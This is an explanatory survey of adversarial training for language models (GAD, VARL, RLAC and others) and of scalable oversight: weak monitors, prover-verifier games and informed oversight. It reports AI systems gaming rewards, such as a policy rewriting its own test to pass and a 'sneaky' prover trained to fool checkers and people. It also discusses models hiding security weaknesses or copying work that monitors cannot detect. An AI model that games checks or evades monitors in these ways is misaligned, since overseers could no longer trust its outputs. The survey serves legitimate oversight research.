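Ye, Dong and colleagues at Microsoft Research introduced GAD (Generative Adversarial Distillation) in November 2025, applying the idea to everyday chat. They trained small models to imitate GPT-5-Chat, an OpenAI model that outsiders can query without seeing its internal probabilities. The discriminator starts as a copy of the policy with an extra output that scores each answer with a single number. Unlike RARO's critic, it writes no reasoning.

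Training began with a warm-up pass through 200,000 prompts, in which the policy learned to predict GPT-5-Chat's answers and the discriminator learned to score those answers above the policy's. In two more passes, the policy trained on the discriminator's scores while the discriminator kept learning from the policy's new answers. For a policy with 7 billion parameters, skipping the discriminator's warm-up cut the final score from 50.8 to 49.0, slightly below the 49.2 from fine-tuning alone.

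These scores come from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which wrote its own answer to each test prompt and rated the policy's answer against it. A score of 50 means GPT-4o rated the two equally good. The largest policy, with 14 billion parameters, scored 50.0 before training, 50.6 after fine-tuning on GPT-5-Chat's answers and 52.1 after GAD. On Dolly, a set of instructions from outside the training data, fine-tuning lowered this policy's score from 49.1 to 48.2, while GAD raised it to 50.4. GAD beat fine-tuning for all five policies on all four test sets. The fine-tuned policy shared more short sequences of words with GPT-5-Chat than the GAD policy did, which Ye, Dong and colleagues take as a sign that fine-tuning makes a policy memorise local wording.

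They also tested what happens if the discriminator stops learning. After the warm-up, they froze the policy, trained a discriminator on its answers for two passes, and then froze the discriminator and used it as the reward. After about 300 steps, the policy was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens (words or pieces of words), close to the limit of 1,536, while GPT-5-Chat's answers averaged 329. With a discriminator that kept learning, the team saw no such collapse over the full run of about 2,400 steps. This is direct evidence that continuing to train the discriminator can prevent the policy from getting high scores in a way that a fixed one allows.

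GAD did not fully control length, though. The 14-billion-parameter policy's answers to the chat prompts averaged 322 tokens before training and 439 after GAD, a third longer than GPT-5-Chat's. After training, all five policies wrote longer answers than the model they were imitating, a difference that an ideal discriminator would have penalised. Length may also have helped their scores, because the instructions to GPT-4o list "level of detail" among the qualities to rate. The largest policy scored slightly higher than GPT-5-Chat's 51.7, which is surprising for an imitator. A preference for longer answers could explain this.

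In *SODA*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) question whether training a chat model requires a discriminator. They collected the policy's answers once, before training, and paired each with GPT-5-Chat's answer to the same prompt. After a brief warm-up, they used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which adjusts the policy to favour the better answer in each pair without a separate checker. They report that SODA matched or beat GAD in 15 of 16 combinations of policy and test set, trained ten times faster and used 27% less peak memory. They also describe GAD as unstable, contrary to its developers' account.

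If this holds up, much of GAD's advantage over fine-tuning comes from contrasting good answers with the policy's own, and collecting the policy's answers once may be enough. This probably does not carry over to reasoning. On DeepMath, the RARO team repeated DPO for three rounds with fresh answers each time, and the largest model scored 36.9% after its best round, down from 44.2% before any training. DPO can make the expert's final answer more likely, but its training pairs contain no reasoning that leads to that answer. SODA also depends on the policy's first answers being almost always worse than the expert's, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, so it suits small models learning from much larger ones.

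### Adding a discriminator to a verifier

Some tasks have a verifier that covers only part of what the overseer wants. A repaired program may pass every test and still be useless to its programmer because the model rewrote the whole thing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combine a verifier with a discriminator in a method called VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning). The reward is a product:

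$$R(x,y) = \mathbb{1}[y \text{ passes the verifier}] \times D(\phi(y), x)$$

The first factor is 1 if the output passes and 0 otherwise. $D$ is the discriminator's estimated probability that the output came from the demonstrations. The function $\phi$ selects the discriminator's input, for example the repaired code without the reasoning before it. Outputs that fail score 0 whatever $D$ is, so the discriminator trains only on outputs that pass.

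Damani and colleagues use the probability $D$ rather than the log-odds because log-odds can be negative, so in a product they could reward the policy more for failing the tests than for a correct repair. If the discriminator gives a correct repair only a 20% chance of being human, its log-odds are $\log(0.2/0.8)$, about −1.39, while a repair that fails the tests scores 0. With $D$ itself, the correct repair scores 0.2.

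The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model to repair Python programs, using 22,000 examples with human repairs, and also trained it with each half of the reward alone for comparison. With the verifier alone, the model became accurate but rewrote programs from scratch, despite instructions not to. With the discriminator alone, it made small edits like a human programmer's, but its accuracy did not improve. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about as high as with the verifier alone, and its edits were close in size to human ones.

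The discriminator-only run seems to conflict with RARO, where a discriminator alone trained a policy to solve mathematics problems. Differences in design could explain this. VARL's discriminator reads one program at a time and returns a probability without reasoning, and RARO lost most of its advantage over fine-tuning when its critic was restricted in either of these ways. A program also contains many more clues about its author than a bare number does. A discriminator can easily see the size of an edit, but it would have to trace the code to find out whether it works.

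VARL's clearest success was against reward hacking. In Countdown-Code, the policy returns two files, one with its arithmetic solution and one with the test that checks it, and it can gain the reward by rewriting the test. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the demonstrations, and one in ten contains this cheat. When trained with the verifier alone, the policy stopped solving the arithmetic problems and rewrote the test instead. Adding a KL penalty towards the fine-tuned model left cheating above 96% at every penalty strength tested. The penalty compares outputs token by token, and a rewritten test can share most of its tokens with a legitimate one. Under VARL, cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell to about 1%. Accuracy on the real test increased from 20% to 60%, nearly as high as in a run that used the real test as its reward.

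Multiplying the two rewards was important here because a rewritten test then scores close to 0 when the discriminator is certain that it came from the policy. If the rewards are added, the same test scores at least 1, while an honest attempt that fails can never score more than 1. For program repair, where the two goals conflict less, adding worked about as well.

The cheating rate stayed at 1%, which is lower than imitation alone would predict, and it is unclear why. An ideal discriminator would start to favour rewritten tests once they became rarer in the policy's outputs than in the demonstrations, which should hold the rate near 10%. The experiment also relied on mostly honest demonstrations, and Damani and colleagues say that VARL will not always prevent hacking.

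### When another model does the grading

Poems, stories and chat have no answer key, so these studies relied on a judge, usually another language model, to evaluate them. The poetry experiment in *Escaping the Verifier* used about 40,000 poems from the Poetry Foundation's website, and GPT-5 wrote a prompt for each. GPT-5 also judged the results, and it rated the largest RARO policy's poem above the human poem 25% of the time, compared with 5.9% for fine-tuning.

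Training was less steady on poems than on mathematics. The rewards of the policy and the critic fluctuated, and so did the policy's results on validation data, although the trend was upwards. The team kept the best checkpoint for each method, so RARO's figure comes from one of the high points. The critic's reasoning about poems was also much weaker than its reasoning about the integral. In the paper's example, it preferred one poem partly for "a more static and inventive feeling".

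GPT-5 did not supply the rewards in this experiment, so the policy could not learn directly what it scores highly. But the critic and GPT-5 are both language models trained on similar text, and they may make the same mistakes. If both overrate vague, solemn imagery, the policy would learn to write more of it, and its writing would seem to improve because GPT-5's scores would rise. On DeepMath, a flaw that the critic missed would have shown up as a wrong answer.

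The story-writing experiment of Damani and colleagues shows how this can happen. The verifier, Google's model Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, compared each of the policy's stories with a human one. The team used a stronger model from another company, GPT-5.5, for the final evaluation to avoid rewarding a policy for pleasing one particular judge. They instructed GPT-5.5 that description should not be mere decoration and that inflated prose is a fault.

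The policy trained on Gemini's verdicts alone still had the highest win rate, slightly above VARL's 22%, when the judge was GPT-5.5 and had been warned about overwriting. It also wrote the stories least like human ones. More than half had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of human stories, and about 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none from the other methods. GPT-5.5 also assigned these labels, so it gave this policy the most wins even though it had classified many of the policy's stories as overwritten.

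VARL had a slightly lower win rate, but its stories were more varied and closer to human writing. No people judged the stories, so we don't know whether readers would think the trade-off worthwhile. The discriminator was given short descriptions of each story's plot, characters and style, written by Gemini, because it relied heavily on length when given the stories themselves. The policy's stories then swung between long and short during training.

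Only Ye, Dong and colleagues used human annotators, who compared GAD's outputs with those of fine-tuning and the original model for three of the five policies. GAD won more than half of the comparisons and lost fewer than 30% in almost every case, so its advantage is not just due to how GPT-4o scores answers. The annotators, too, may have preferred longer answers. They were also judging replies to ordinary chat requests, which people can assess fairly well. A similar panel would be of little use for judging a proof that none of its members could follow.

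## Whether a checker as able as the policy is enough

When nobody can fully check the policy's outputs, the case for trusting an adversarial discriminator rests on four premises:

1. The checker is at least as able as the policy.
2. The checker has the information that bears on the output's quality.
3. Training corrects the checker's errors as fast as the policy finds them.
4. The labels in that training are right.

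If all four conditions hold, the policy has no lasting way to raise its score except by doing the task better. Any trick that fools the checker stops working soon after a correct label arrives, because the checker has the ability and the information to learn from that label.

The first premise could mean either that the checker can do the task as well as the policy or that it can judge the policy's attempts reliably. Equal skill at the task is easy to arrange, because developers can build the checker from the same language model as the policy. But the argument depends on reliable judgment, which equal skill doesn't guarantee. RARO's critic shares all its weights with the policy, yet it fell well short of a true verifier on DeepMath.

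People who think a checker as able as the policy is enough usually also claim that checking work is easier than producing it. If so, a model could judge work that is better than anything it could write itself.

### Checking and producing

Jan Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk from his time at OpenAI, called this a general principle. His first example was software. Finding a bug in a large program is hard, but if a model points to a line and supplies an input on which that line goes wrong, a person can confirm the bug fairly easily. In computer science, the formal version of this idea is the class NP, which contains problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly. A standard example is finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point once and returns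 to the start. Anyone can check a proposed route by following it, but finding one in a large network can take impractically long.

Leike's essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* adds cases from ordinary life. Sports fans can tell who is winning without being able to play at that level, and buyers can compare phones they could never build. The essay also gives figures for peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Leike estimates that a paper takes over 1,000 hours to write and that its four reviews take about twelve hours in total. Yet separate committees agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time.

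Chance alone could produce much of that agreement. If each committee accepts a quarter of submissions, two committees choosing at random would agree on 62.5% of them. Reviewers can also agree on a wrong judgment. Leike limits the conclusion to writing a paper that gets into the conference, which is a narrower task than writing a good one.

His talk also raised exceptions. Encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption, and signing your name is easier than telling whether a scribble is your signature. A member of the audience answered that digital signatures are the opposite, since only the holder of a secret key can produce one but anyone can check it. The essay mentions food supplements, which buyers cannot judge without laboratory equipment, and notes that poor products often flood markets like this.

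Even within NP, the advantage covers only claims that a solution exists. If the policy outputs a Hamiltonian cycle, the checker can follow it. If the policy's answer is that a network has no such cycle, computer scientists know of no short proof that works in general, so the checker may have to do the search itself. Many hard-to-verify outputs involve implicit negative claims like this one, such as that a program has no bugs or that a proof has no gaps.

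The comparison between checking and producing also leaves out that the policy is rewarded for any output that passes, whether or not it is good. The checker therefore has to detect faults that happen to be well hidden, and hiding a fault may be easier than finding it. Leike's essay grants that adversarial inputs may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones, such as malicious training code that plants a backdoor in a model by controlling the source of random numbers. A reviewer who didn't know this was possible would see nothing wrong with the code.

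On hard problems, a checker may need to be more than 99% accurate for most of the answers it rewards to be right. Suppose the policy gets a problem right in one attempt out of 1,000, and the checker judges 99% of right answers and 99% of wrong answers correctly. In 100,000 attempts there are 100 right answers, and the checker accepts 99 of them. It also accepts 999 of the 99,900 wrong ones, so about 91% of the answers it rewards are wrong.

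Whether a checker with 99% accuracy is safe to train against depends on what kind of errors it makes. If it errs at random, a given wrong answer earns the reward once in a hundred tries and a right answer earns it ninety-nine times, so training still favours right answers in the long run. But if all 999 wrong answers contain the same fallacy and the checker accepts it every time, those answers earn full reward and are ten times as common as the right solution, so training will probably strengthen the fallacy first.

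Leike's plan for harder tasks is to give the human judge an AI assistant. At the first level, people can judge outputs unaided. They use that judgment to train an assistant, such as a model that finds bugs, and with its help they can judge second-level outputs, such as a whole code base. Repeating the step lets them judge still harder outputs. He said the plan's weak point is that it is hard to know which level a task is on, so people may start to trust an assistant on work they can no longer check.

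### Measuring the gap within one model

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tried to measure how well the same model produces, judges and criticises summaries. They fine-tuned language models to summarise some aspect of a passage, say whether a summary had a flaw, and describe the flaw. The same model learned all three tasks, so the judge and the writer had the same underlying knowledge. The experiment therefore directly tests a checker that is exactly as able as the policy.

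The team compared the abilities by the quality of the answer each one leads to. The *generator* score is the average quality of a single answer. For the *discriminator* score, the model writes two answers and keeps the one it rates as less likely to be flawed. For the *critique* score, it writes a criticism of each answer, people rate each criticism's validity and severity, and the answer with the milder criticism is kept. If quality means the chance of beating a single random answer, the generator scores 50% by definition, and a perfect judge of two answers can reach only 75%.

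On summaries, choosing an answer with either the discriminator or critiques worked better than using a single answer, and the discriminator did better than critiques. The gap between the two stayed roughly constant as models grew. Among synthetic tasks with known answers, the discriminator did better on 3-SAT, in which the model looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, while critiques did better on adding six-digit numbers and on RACE, a reading-comprehension test.

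These results support the first premise up to a point, because having a model choose between its own answers usually improved the result. The exception was tasks that the model could not do at all, where choosing made no difference. Choosing the better of two answers is also a much easier test for a judge than reinforcement learning, which gives the policy thousands of chances to find flaws the judge misses. The team also relied on human ratings of the summaries, although their own experiments had shown that people miss flaws. Readers found about 50% more flaws when they had the model's critiques.

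The gap between discriminator and critiques is harder to interpret. Saunders and colleagues thought it meant that large models may have relevant knowledge that they do not put into words. They also noted that the discriminator might recognise a labeller's writing style and predict a flaw because that person's summaries tend to have them, without detecting one. Leike, a co-author, wrote in his essay that the gap was surprisingly small, but he found it worrying that it didn't shrink in larger models. The models in this study date from the GPT-3 era and had no reinforcement learning, so the sizes of these gaps are weak evidence about current systems.

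### Learning to check without learning to produce

A more recent result separates checking from producing much more sharply. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, studied checkers that use a language model's own probabilities as the score. If training turns a reference model $\pi_{ref}$ into a new model $\pi$, the score of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

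$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\beta$ is a fixed scale. Raising an answer's score means raising the probability that the model writes it. It would therefore seem that such a checker has to learn to produce correct answers in order to recognise them.

Razin and colleagues proved that it doesn't. They call a checker a verifier with margin $\delta$ if it scores every correct answer at least $\delta$ above every wrong one. The model can meet that standard even if its total probability of answering correctly satisfies

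$$\pi(\text{correct}\mid x) \le \pi_{ref}(\text{correct}\mid x)\cdot e^{\delta/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model finds a correct answer once in a billion attempts. We can multiply the probability of every correct answer by ten and shrink all the other probabilities slightly to make room. Every correct answer then scores $\beta \ln 10$ above every wrong one, so the ranking is perfect, but the model still writes a correct answer only about once in 100 million attempts. The score depends on how much an answer's probability has changed, so a correct answer can score well and still be very unlikely.

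The theorem shows that such a checker can exist, but not that training will find it, so the team ran an experiment with Hamiltonian cycles. They trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on pairs of routes through a network, only one of which was a valid cycle. On new networks, the checker ranked the pairs correctly 99.3% of the time. When the team asked the same model to produce a cycle, it never succeeded, even for the networks it had trained on.

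So a checker can be much better at judging than at producing, and the first premise does not require it to match the policy at the task itself. The experiment favored the checker in some ways, because checking a route is a mechanical procedure and no policy was searching for invalid routes that the checker would accept. The paper's main finding is that checkers of this kind rely heavily on the particular words in an answer, and they often become less accurate than other checkers when someone paraphrases or translates the answers. This is a concern for training, because a policy's wording changes constantly as it trains.

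### Whether a weaker monitor can keep up

If a checker doesn't need the policy's skill at the task, a smaller and weaker model might be enough, but researchers disagree about this. In *High-Compute Alignment & Control*, Noam Brown presented slides by another researcher, Stephen McAleer, and said where his own view differed. McAleer expects weak monitors to fail. A small model may be easier to trust, but reinforcement learning keeps making agents more capable, and eventually they will outsmart it. He therefore wants checkers that improve with computing power as agents do, and proposes training a robust grader.

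Brown called this a valid concern, but he thinks a smaller model may be able to monitor a more capable one because monitoring is the easier task. The talk includes no measurements to support either view.

Their disagreement depends on whether monitoring is easier by enough to make up for the gap in ability that develops between the two models. For a Hamiltonian cycle, the work of checking a route grows roughly in proportion to its length, while the work of finding one can grow far faster, so a weak monitor could check a much stronger solver. But suppose an agent proposes changes to a company's computer network, and only someone who can trace their combined effects several steps ahead would see the harm. Monitoring then takes nearly as much skill as planning the changes, and an agent only slightly more able than the monitor could get past it.

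One experiment from 2024 tested a weaker checker on an easy task. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a larger and a smaller model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics problems. The larger model, the *prover*, wrote solutions. The smaller one was a learned checker that estimated whether each solution was correct. (They call it a verifier, but it is not a fixed program.)

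In each round, the team first trained the checker to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the provers of earlier rounds. Then they trained the prover against that checker. A prompt randomly assigned the prover a "helpful" role, which required a correct solution, or a "sneaky" role, which required an incorrect one. Any solution that fitted its role received a higher reward than any that didn't, and among those that fitted, more convincing solutions received higher rewards. The sneaky role thus produced a steady supply of wrong solutions designed to fool the checker, and the team labelled them using the known answers.

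Kirchner and colleagues aimed for two properties borrowed from the theory of interactive proofs. *Completeness* means that the helpful prover always gives correct solutions and the checker accepts them. *Soundness* means that no prover of the same type can get an incorrect solution accepted. They proved that both properties hold exactly when the players are in equilibrium in a game where the checker commits to a strategy first and the prover responds as well as it can. They assumed that the prover could be any fixed rule for turning problems into solutions, but real networks are more limited, and training isn't guaranteed to reach the equilibrium.

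In practice, the small checker became harder to fool over the rounds, which supports Brown's view. The helpful prover's solutions also became easier for people to judge, although people took no part in the training. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, described a human test in which judges had 45 seconds per solution and became more accurate and faster over the rounds. When the team instead trained a prover only to be correct, people found its solutions harder to judge.

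Other results are closer to what McAleer expects. Training also made the sneaky prover better at deceiving people, who became worse at spotting its errors. The helpful prover was clearer but less accurate than the prover trained only for correctness, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*. Leike suggested that the model could reason privately before writing a clear solution, which might reduce the tax, but the team had not tried it. The experiment also depended on known answers to easy problems, so it doesn't show whether a small checker would remain effective on work that nobody can label.

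### Checking an agent that plans

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, has a deeper objection to the first premise. He grants that developers today build the checker and the policy from similar language models, but doubts that this will carry over to more powerful systems whose intelligence consists of planning ahead, reasoning from goals to means, brainstorming and continuing to learn. If such an agent plans towards a bad end, an equally capable checker would presumably have to plan and reason too, but towards a good end. That checker would itself be an aligned agent of the same power, which nobody knows how to make, so building it would require already having solved the problem it was meant to solve.

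Leike argued for the opposite conclusion in a 2024 talk. If bad behaviour is easier to detect than to produce, and if training has drawn out a monitor's full ability, then an agent of similar size could not misbehave undetected. Leike treats drawing out that ability as a training problem on which researchers can measure progress. If Byrnes is right, however, getting a powerful planner to put all its ability into honest monitoring is itself the alignment problem.

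The objection applies to some checkers more than others. The model that recognises Hamiltonian cycles doesn't need goals or plans, and most discriminators today answer one question about one finished output. The objection becomes serious when a checker can recognise that an action is harmful only by working out where a long plan leads. It is also a reason to be warier of sharing weights between the critic and the policy. Sharing weights guarantees that the critic is as able as the policy, but if the policy had acquired bad aims, the critic might have them too.

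Byrnes adds that a penalty for lying during training is in effect a penalty for getting caught, so an agent could learn to lie more carefully. He gives little weight to the success of learned classifiers such as spam filters, because none of them faced an agent waiting for an opportunity.

### RLAC: naming one fault and testing it

Developers can give the checker an easier task instead of making it more able. Confirming that a program has no bugs is hard, but a single failing test shows that it has one. RLAC (Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic), a method from November 2025, uses this asymmetry. Its critic identifies one likely fault in an output instead of giving an overall score, and an outside tool called a *validator* tests whether the fault is real. If it is, the critic earns a reward of 1 and the policy earns 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed.

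Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, begin with a task that has many requirements. Let $C(x)$ be the set of requirements for a prompt $x$, and let $R(x,y,c)$ be 1 if the output $y$ meets requirement $c$ and 0 if it doesn't. An output is correct only if it meets all of them, in which case the smallest value of $R$ is 1. The goal is therefore to find the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\min_{c\in C(x)} R(x,y,c)\Big]$$

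A program may have endlessly many requirements, one for each possible input, so nobody can compute this minimum by checking them all. RLAC has a critic $\kappa$ search for the failing requirement instead:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\kappa}\ \ \mathbb{E}_{x}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{c\sim\kappa(\cdot\mid x,y)}\big[R(x,y,c)\big]$$

The two expressions are equal if the critic always finds a failing requirement when there is one. A real critic misses some faults, so a faulty output sometimes earns 1. But as long as the validator is right, a correct output always earns 1, whatever the critic proposes. This is a large improvement on an ordinary learned checker, which can also give low rewards to correct outputs.

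Training alternates between the policy and the critic. The policy writes several outputs for each prompt, and the critic proposes faults in them for the validator to test. Direct Preference Optimization then trains the policy to favour outputs that passed the validator's tests over those that failed, and the critic to favour proposals that exposed a real fault over those that didn't.

In one of the paper's examples, the policy has to write a function that resizes the canvas in a drawing program. The canvas is a grid in which 1 is a filled pixel and 0 an empty one, and any new area should be filled with empty pixels. The policy's function returns a blank grid of the new size, which erases the drawing. An untrained critic generated a test that resizes an empty canvas to two pixels by two. The correct result is also blank, so the faulty function would pass and the policy would receive a reward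 of 1. After training, the critic detected that the code never copies the old pixels, and it generated a test that resizes a completely filled two-by-two canvas to three by three. A correct function returns four filled pixels and five empty ones, but the policy's function returns nine empty ones, so the policy receives 0 and the critic receives 1.

Each test needs a correct result to compare against, but the dataset contained no reference solutions. Wu and colleagues had a language model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, write solutions and kept those that passed the dataset's own tests. The validator runs the critic's test on both the program being checked and the reference solution, then compares the results. The validator can be wrong, because a program that erased the drawing would pass the test if the reference solution erased it too. When the team used GPT-4o to write the reference solutions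 instead, the final results were almost the same.

### What RLAC achieved

For biographies, the validator first checks that the disputed claim appears in the sentence the critic cites, so the critic cannot dispute a claim the biography never made. Then a component of FactScore, an automatic fact-checking method, compares the claim with Wikipedia. Wu and colleagues used 120 people as biography subjects for training and another 50 for testing. They compared RLAC with a method that checks every fact in a biography or runs all the prepared tests on a program. They also trained policies against fixed learned reward models.

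| Task and model size | Before training | Fixed reward model | Checking everything | RLAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, 4 sentences, 8B | 69.6 | 65.4 | 78.6 | 79.6 |
| Biographies, 8 sentences, 4B | 61.9 | 67.7 | 77.5 | 81.7 |
| Biographies, 8 sentences, 8B | 65.3 | 72.3 | 86.7 | 88.9 |
| Medical topics, 8 sentences, 4B | 90.9 | 93.7 | 94.5 | 95.5 |
| Code, 7B base model | 50.8 | 49.1 | 52.3 | 53.2 |
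| Code, 7B instruction-tuned model | 55.1 | 55.3 | 55.9 | 56.6 |

The figures for the texts are the percentage of facts that FactScore marked correct, and the figures for code are average pass rates across several standard benchmarks.

RLAC's reduction in checking is more notable than its gains over full checking. For eight-sentence biographies, the 8-billion-parameter policy needed about 77,000 validator calls with RLAC and 439,000 with full checking. On code, RLAC trained on 2,000 problems and ran 192,000 tests, while the method that ran every prepared test trained on about 22,000 problems and ran 7.86 million tests. A critic that looks for the weakest point apparently finds most of what an exhaustive search would find.

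The quality gains are less certain. FactScore was both the validator and the measure of the results, so a policy that had learned to exploit FactScore's mistakes would look better than it was. RLAC's largest biography model also stated slightly fewer correct facts per biography than the fully checked model, 24.3 against 25.1, and its percentage of correct facts was higher only because it made fewer errors. On code, RLAC's average advantage over running all prepared tests is less than one point, but it was measured with the benchmarks' own tests, which are separate from the validator.

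The team also removed parts of the method in tests with the 4-billion-parameter model on eight-sentence biographies. When random verdicts replaced the validator's, the share of correct facts fell to 60.7%, below the untrained model's. With a real validator and a critic that had stopped learning, the share reached 82.5%, slightly above RLAC's 81.7%. But this policy's biographies contained only 17.8 correct facts each, compared with 21.6 for RLAC and 19.6 for the untrained model, so its percentage rose partly because the biographies made fewer claims.

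In these biography experiments, the policy and the critic started from the same model and so had equal ability, but that was not enough by itself. In the run with the 8-billion-parameter model, factual accuracy first fell from 65.3% to 64.1% because the critic's early objections were often trivial or mistaken. The critic needed both training and the validator's verdicts before it could help the policy.

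### Where no test settles the matter

Wu and colleagues expect RLAC to extend to stories and scientific writing, but it is unclear what could serve as the validator for a story. A critic might name a plausible fault, such as that the story does not set up its ending, but no tool can test that claim. The overseer would have to ask a person or another model to judge it, and using a model would again leave the final decision to a learned checker.

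An OpenAI experiment suggests how much is lost without a test. Leike described a critic that the company trained on code containing bugs people had inserted. It missed fewer of these bugs than ChatGPT did. The researchers then asked people to tell working programs from faulty ones without running the code or writing tests. People with the critic's comments were more accurate on average, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. Leike hoped that a stronger critic would show a clearer effect.

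Sometimes a validator exists but the overseer cannot safely use it. If a program may contain code that attacks the machine it runs on, the overseer has to review the code before running any test. Leike concedes that rewriting such a program from scratch might be easier than finding a hidden flaw. In other cases, testing the fault is as hard as the original task. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a plan to deal with climate change. Judging it may raise complex economic questions, and answering those may require predictions about the climate.

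RLAC also treats one fault as enough to fail an output. This suits programs and proofs, but an essay may be mediocre without containing any mistake, and a research plan with one small weakness may be much better than a plan with ten, yet the objective gives both plans zero. Even after training, the largest model's eight-sentence biographies contained about three false statements on average, so a perfect critic would have failed nearly all of them. If every output for a prompt fails, training has no passing output to prefer, and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. RLAC avoided this because its critic was imperfect and was more likely to find an error in a biography with twelve false statements than in one with three.

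A critic that looks for faults can also reward a policy for leaving things out, since a biography that says almost nothing gives it nothing to dispute. In the experiments, the instruction to write four or eight sentences limited this, but the policy trained with the frozen critic still moved toward leaving things out. A validator can penalise omissions only if the overseer can state in advance what an output must contain.

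Some faults are also harmful only in combination. Leike worries that a capable model could slip small security weaknesses into its code, too subtle for reviewers to notice, and later exploit them together. To catch this, the critic would have to propose the whole combination as a single fault, and the validator would need a test that uses every weakness at once.

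## What the policy knows about its output that the checker does not

A checker as capable as the policy can still misjudge an output, because it usually sees only the finished result, while the policy also has the information that went into making it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, called closing this gap the *informed oversight problem*. He argued that the checker can fail even when it is smarter than the policy.

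Here, the policy "knows" something if the information is in its weights, or in the computation behind the output, and affects what it produces. The argument doesn't depend on whether the policy is aware of anything.

### When a high score means good work

Christiano's argument starts with a case where oversight works. The judge has all the information the policy has, and perhaps more, and scores each output by its best estimate of quality. The policy then cannot predict which outputs the judge will overrate or underrate, so as far as it can tell, the output most likely to score well is the one most likely to be good.

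Write $U$ for the true quality of an output, $I_P$ for the policy's information and $I_J$ for the judge's. The reward is the judge's estimate, $\mathbb{E}[U\mid I_J]$. If $I_J$ includes everything in $I_P$, a standard rule of probability gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid I_J]\ \big|\ I_P\big] = \mathbb{E}[U\mid I_P]$$

The left side is the score to expect given the policy's information, and the right side is the quality to expect. They are equal for every output, so maximising one maximises the other. The judge can still make mistakes. If it misreads one proof in ten and nothing in the policy's information indicates which, the policy cannot exploit the errors. (The equation does assume that the judge draws the right conclusions from its information, which takes ability.)

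The equation can fail when the policy has information that the judge lacks, and the policy always has some such information about its own output. In the earlier example, a user asks for an original picture and gets an altered copy. An original is worth 1 and a copy 0. The judge cannot tell them apart by looking, but it has learned that 5% of such pictures are copies, so it scores each one 0.95. That is the right estimate given the judge's information. But given the policy's information that it has just made a copy, the expected quality is 0, while the expected score is still 0.95.

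If copying spreads to half of all pictures, a well-informed judge will lower its scores to 0.5 for originals as well as copies, so the policy still gains nothing by being original. A more intelligent judge may detect subtler signs of copying, but it can't detect copying that leaves no signs in the picture.

### The price of rare detection

A policy needs only one source to copy from, but a judge has to consider every picture that might have been the source before it can rule out copying. Suppose there are ten million of these, and the judge has time to compare the output with 1,000 chosen at random. Even if it always recognises a copy when it sees the source alongside, it will catch only one copy in 10,000. If it were given the source's place in the collection, which is a seven-digit number, it could identify the copy immediately.

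Suppose also that an undetected copy scores 1.0, because the source was excellent, and the policy's best original work scores 0.9. If the judge gives a copy it catches a score of $-P$, the average reward for copying is

$$0.9999\times 1.0 - 0.0001\times P$$

This is below 0.9 only if $P$ is greater than 999.

William Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, proposed penalties of this kind as a general method. The overseer needs a test with any nonzero probability of catching forbidden outputs, and sets the penalty in inverse proportion to that probability. Saunders quotes Jeremy Bentham's 1789 argument that a punishment must be larger when it is less certain. Saunders's standard is stricter than the one above, since he wants the average reward for a known offence to be below zero. With these numbers, the penalty would have to exceed 9,999.

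The penalty can change the policy only if it appears in training. Commenters on the proposal, in *Improbable oversight an attempt at informed oversight*, pointed out that a penalty with a one-in-a-billion chance may never appear, which would leave the policy the same as if there were no penalty. They estimated that learning an action's average reward to within an error $\epsilon$ takes a number of samples equal to the reward's variance divided by $\epsilon^2$. If the penalty for copying is 1,999, the average reward for a copy is 0.8 and the variance is about 400, so learning that average to within 0.05 takes about 160,000 copies. That is feasible in a large training run, but a one-in-a-billion chance of detection would raise the number to 16 billion.

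GRPO makes matters worse because it divides advantages by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. In a group with eight undetected copies and eight originals, the copies have an advantage of +1 and the originals −1. If the judge catches one of the copies, that copy's advantage is about −3.9, whether the penalty is 999 or a million. If this happens only once in 10,000 copies, it cannot outweigh the gains from the others. For a larger penalty to deter copying, the overseer would have to leave out the division, as RARO does.

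One commenter argued that a sufficiently intelligent policy could calculate the average penalty without ever being penalised. Another replied that reinforcement learning shapes a policy's goals only through the rewards it gives, so the policy must receive very large penalties at some point in training. The overseer could stage examples of plagiarism and penalise those, but the policy might learn to avoid only the staged methods and still use ones that nobody had thought of.

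Large penalties can also discourage honest work. Saunders imagines a policy choosing whether to write about Shakespeare or an obscure blog post. So many books discuss Shakespeare that an honest essay about him is likely to resemble one by accident. The policy therefore picks the blog post, even if the Shakespeare essay would be more valuable. The same can happen with pictures. If the judge wrongly flags one original in 10,000, a penalty of 999 cuts the average reward for original work from 0.9 to 0.8, while copying still averages 0.9. When the judge flags originals as often as copies, no penalty can deter copying.

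### Search engines and disguised copies

A real judge could use a search index to look for close matches among all ten million pictures at once, rather than comparing pictures at random. The overseer would then not need huge penalties. If a copy scores zero when the judge catches it, copying is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeds 10%, and a good index should catch plain copies much more often than that.

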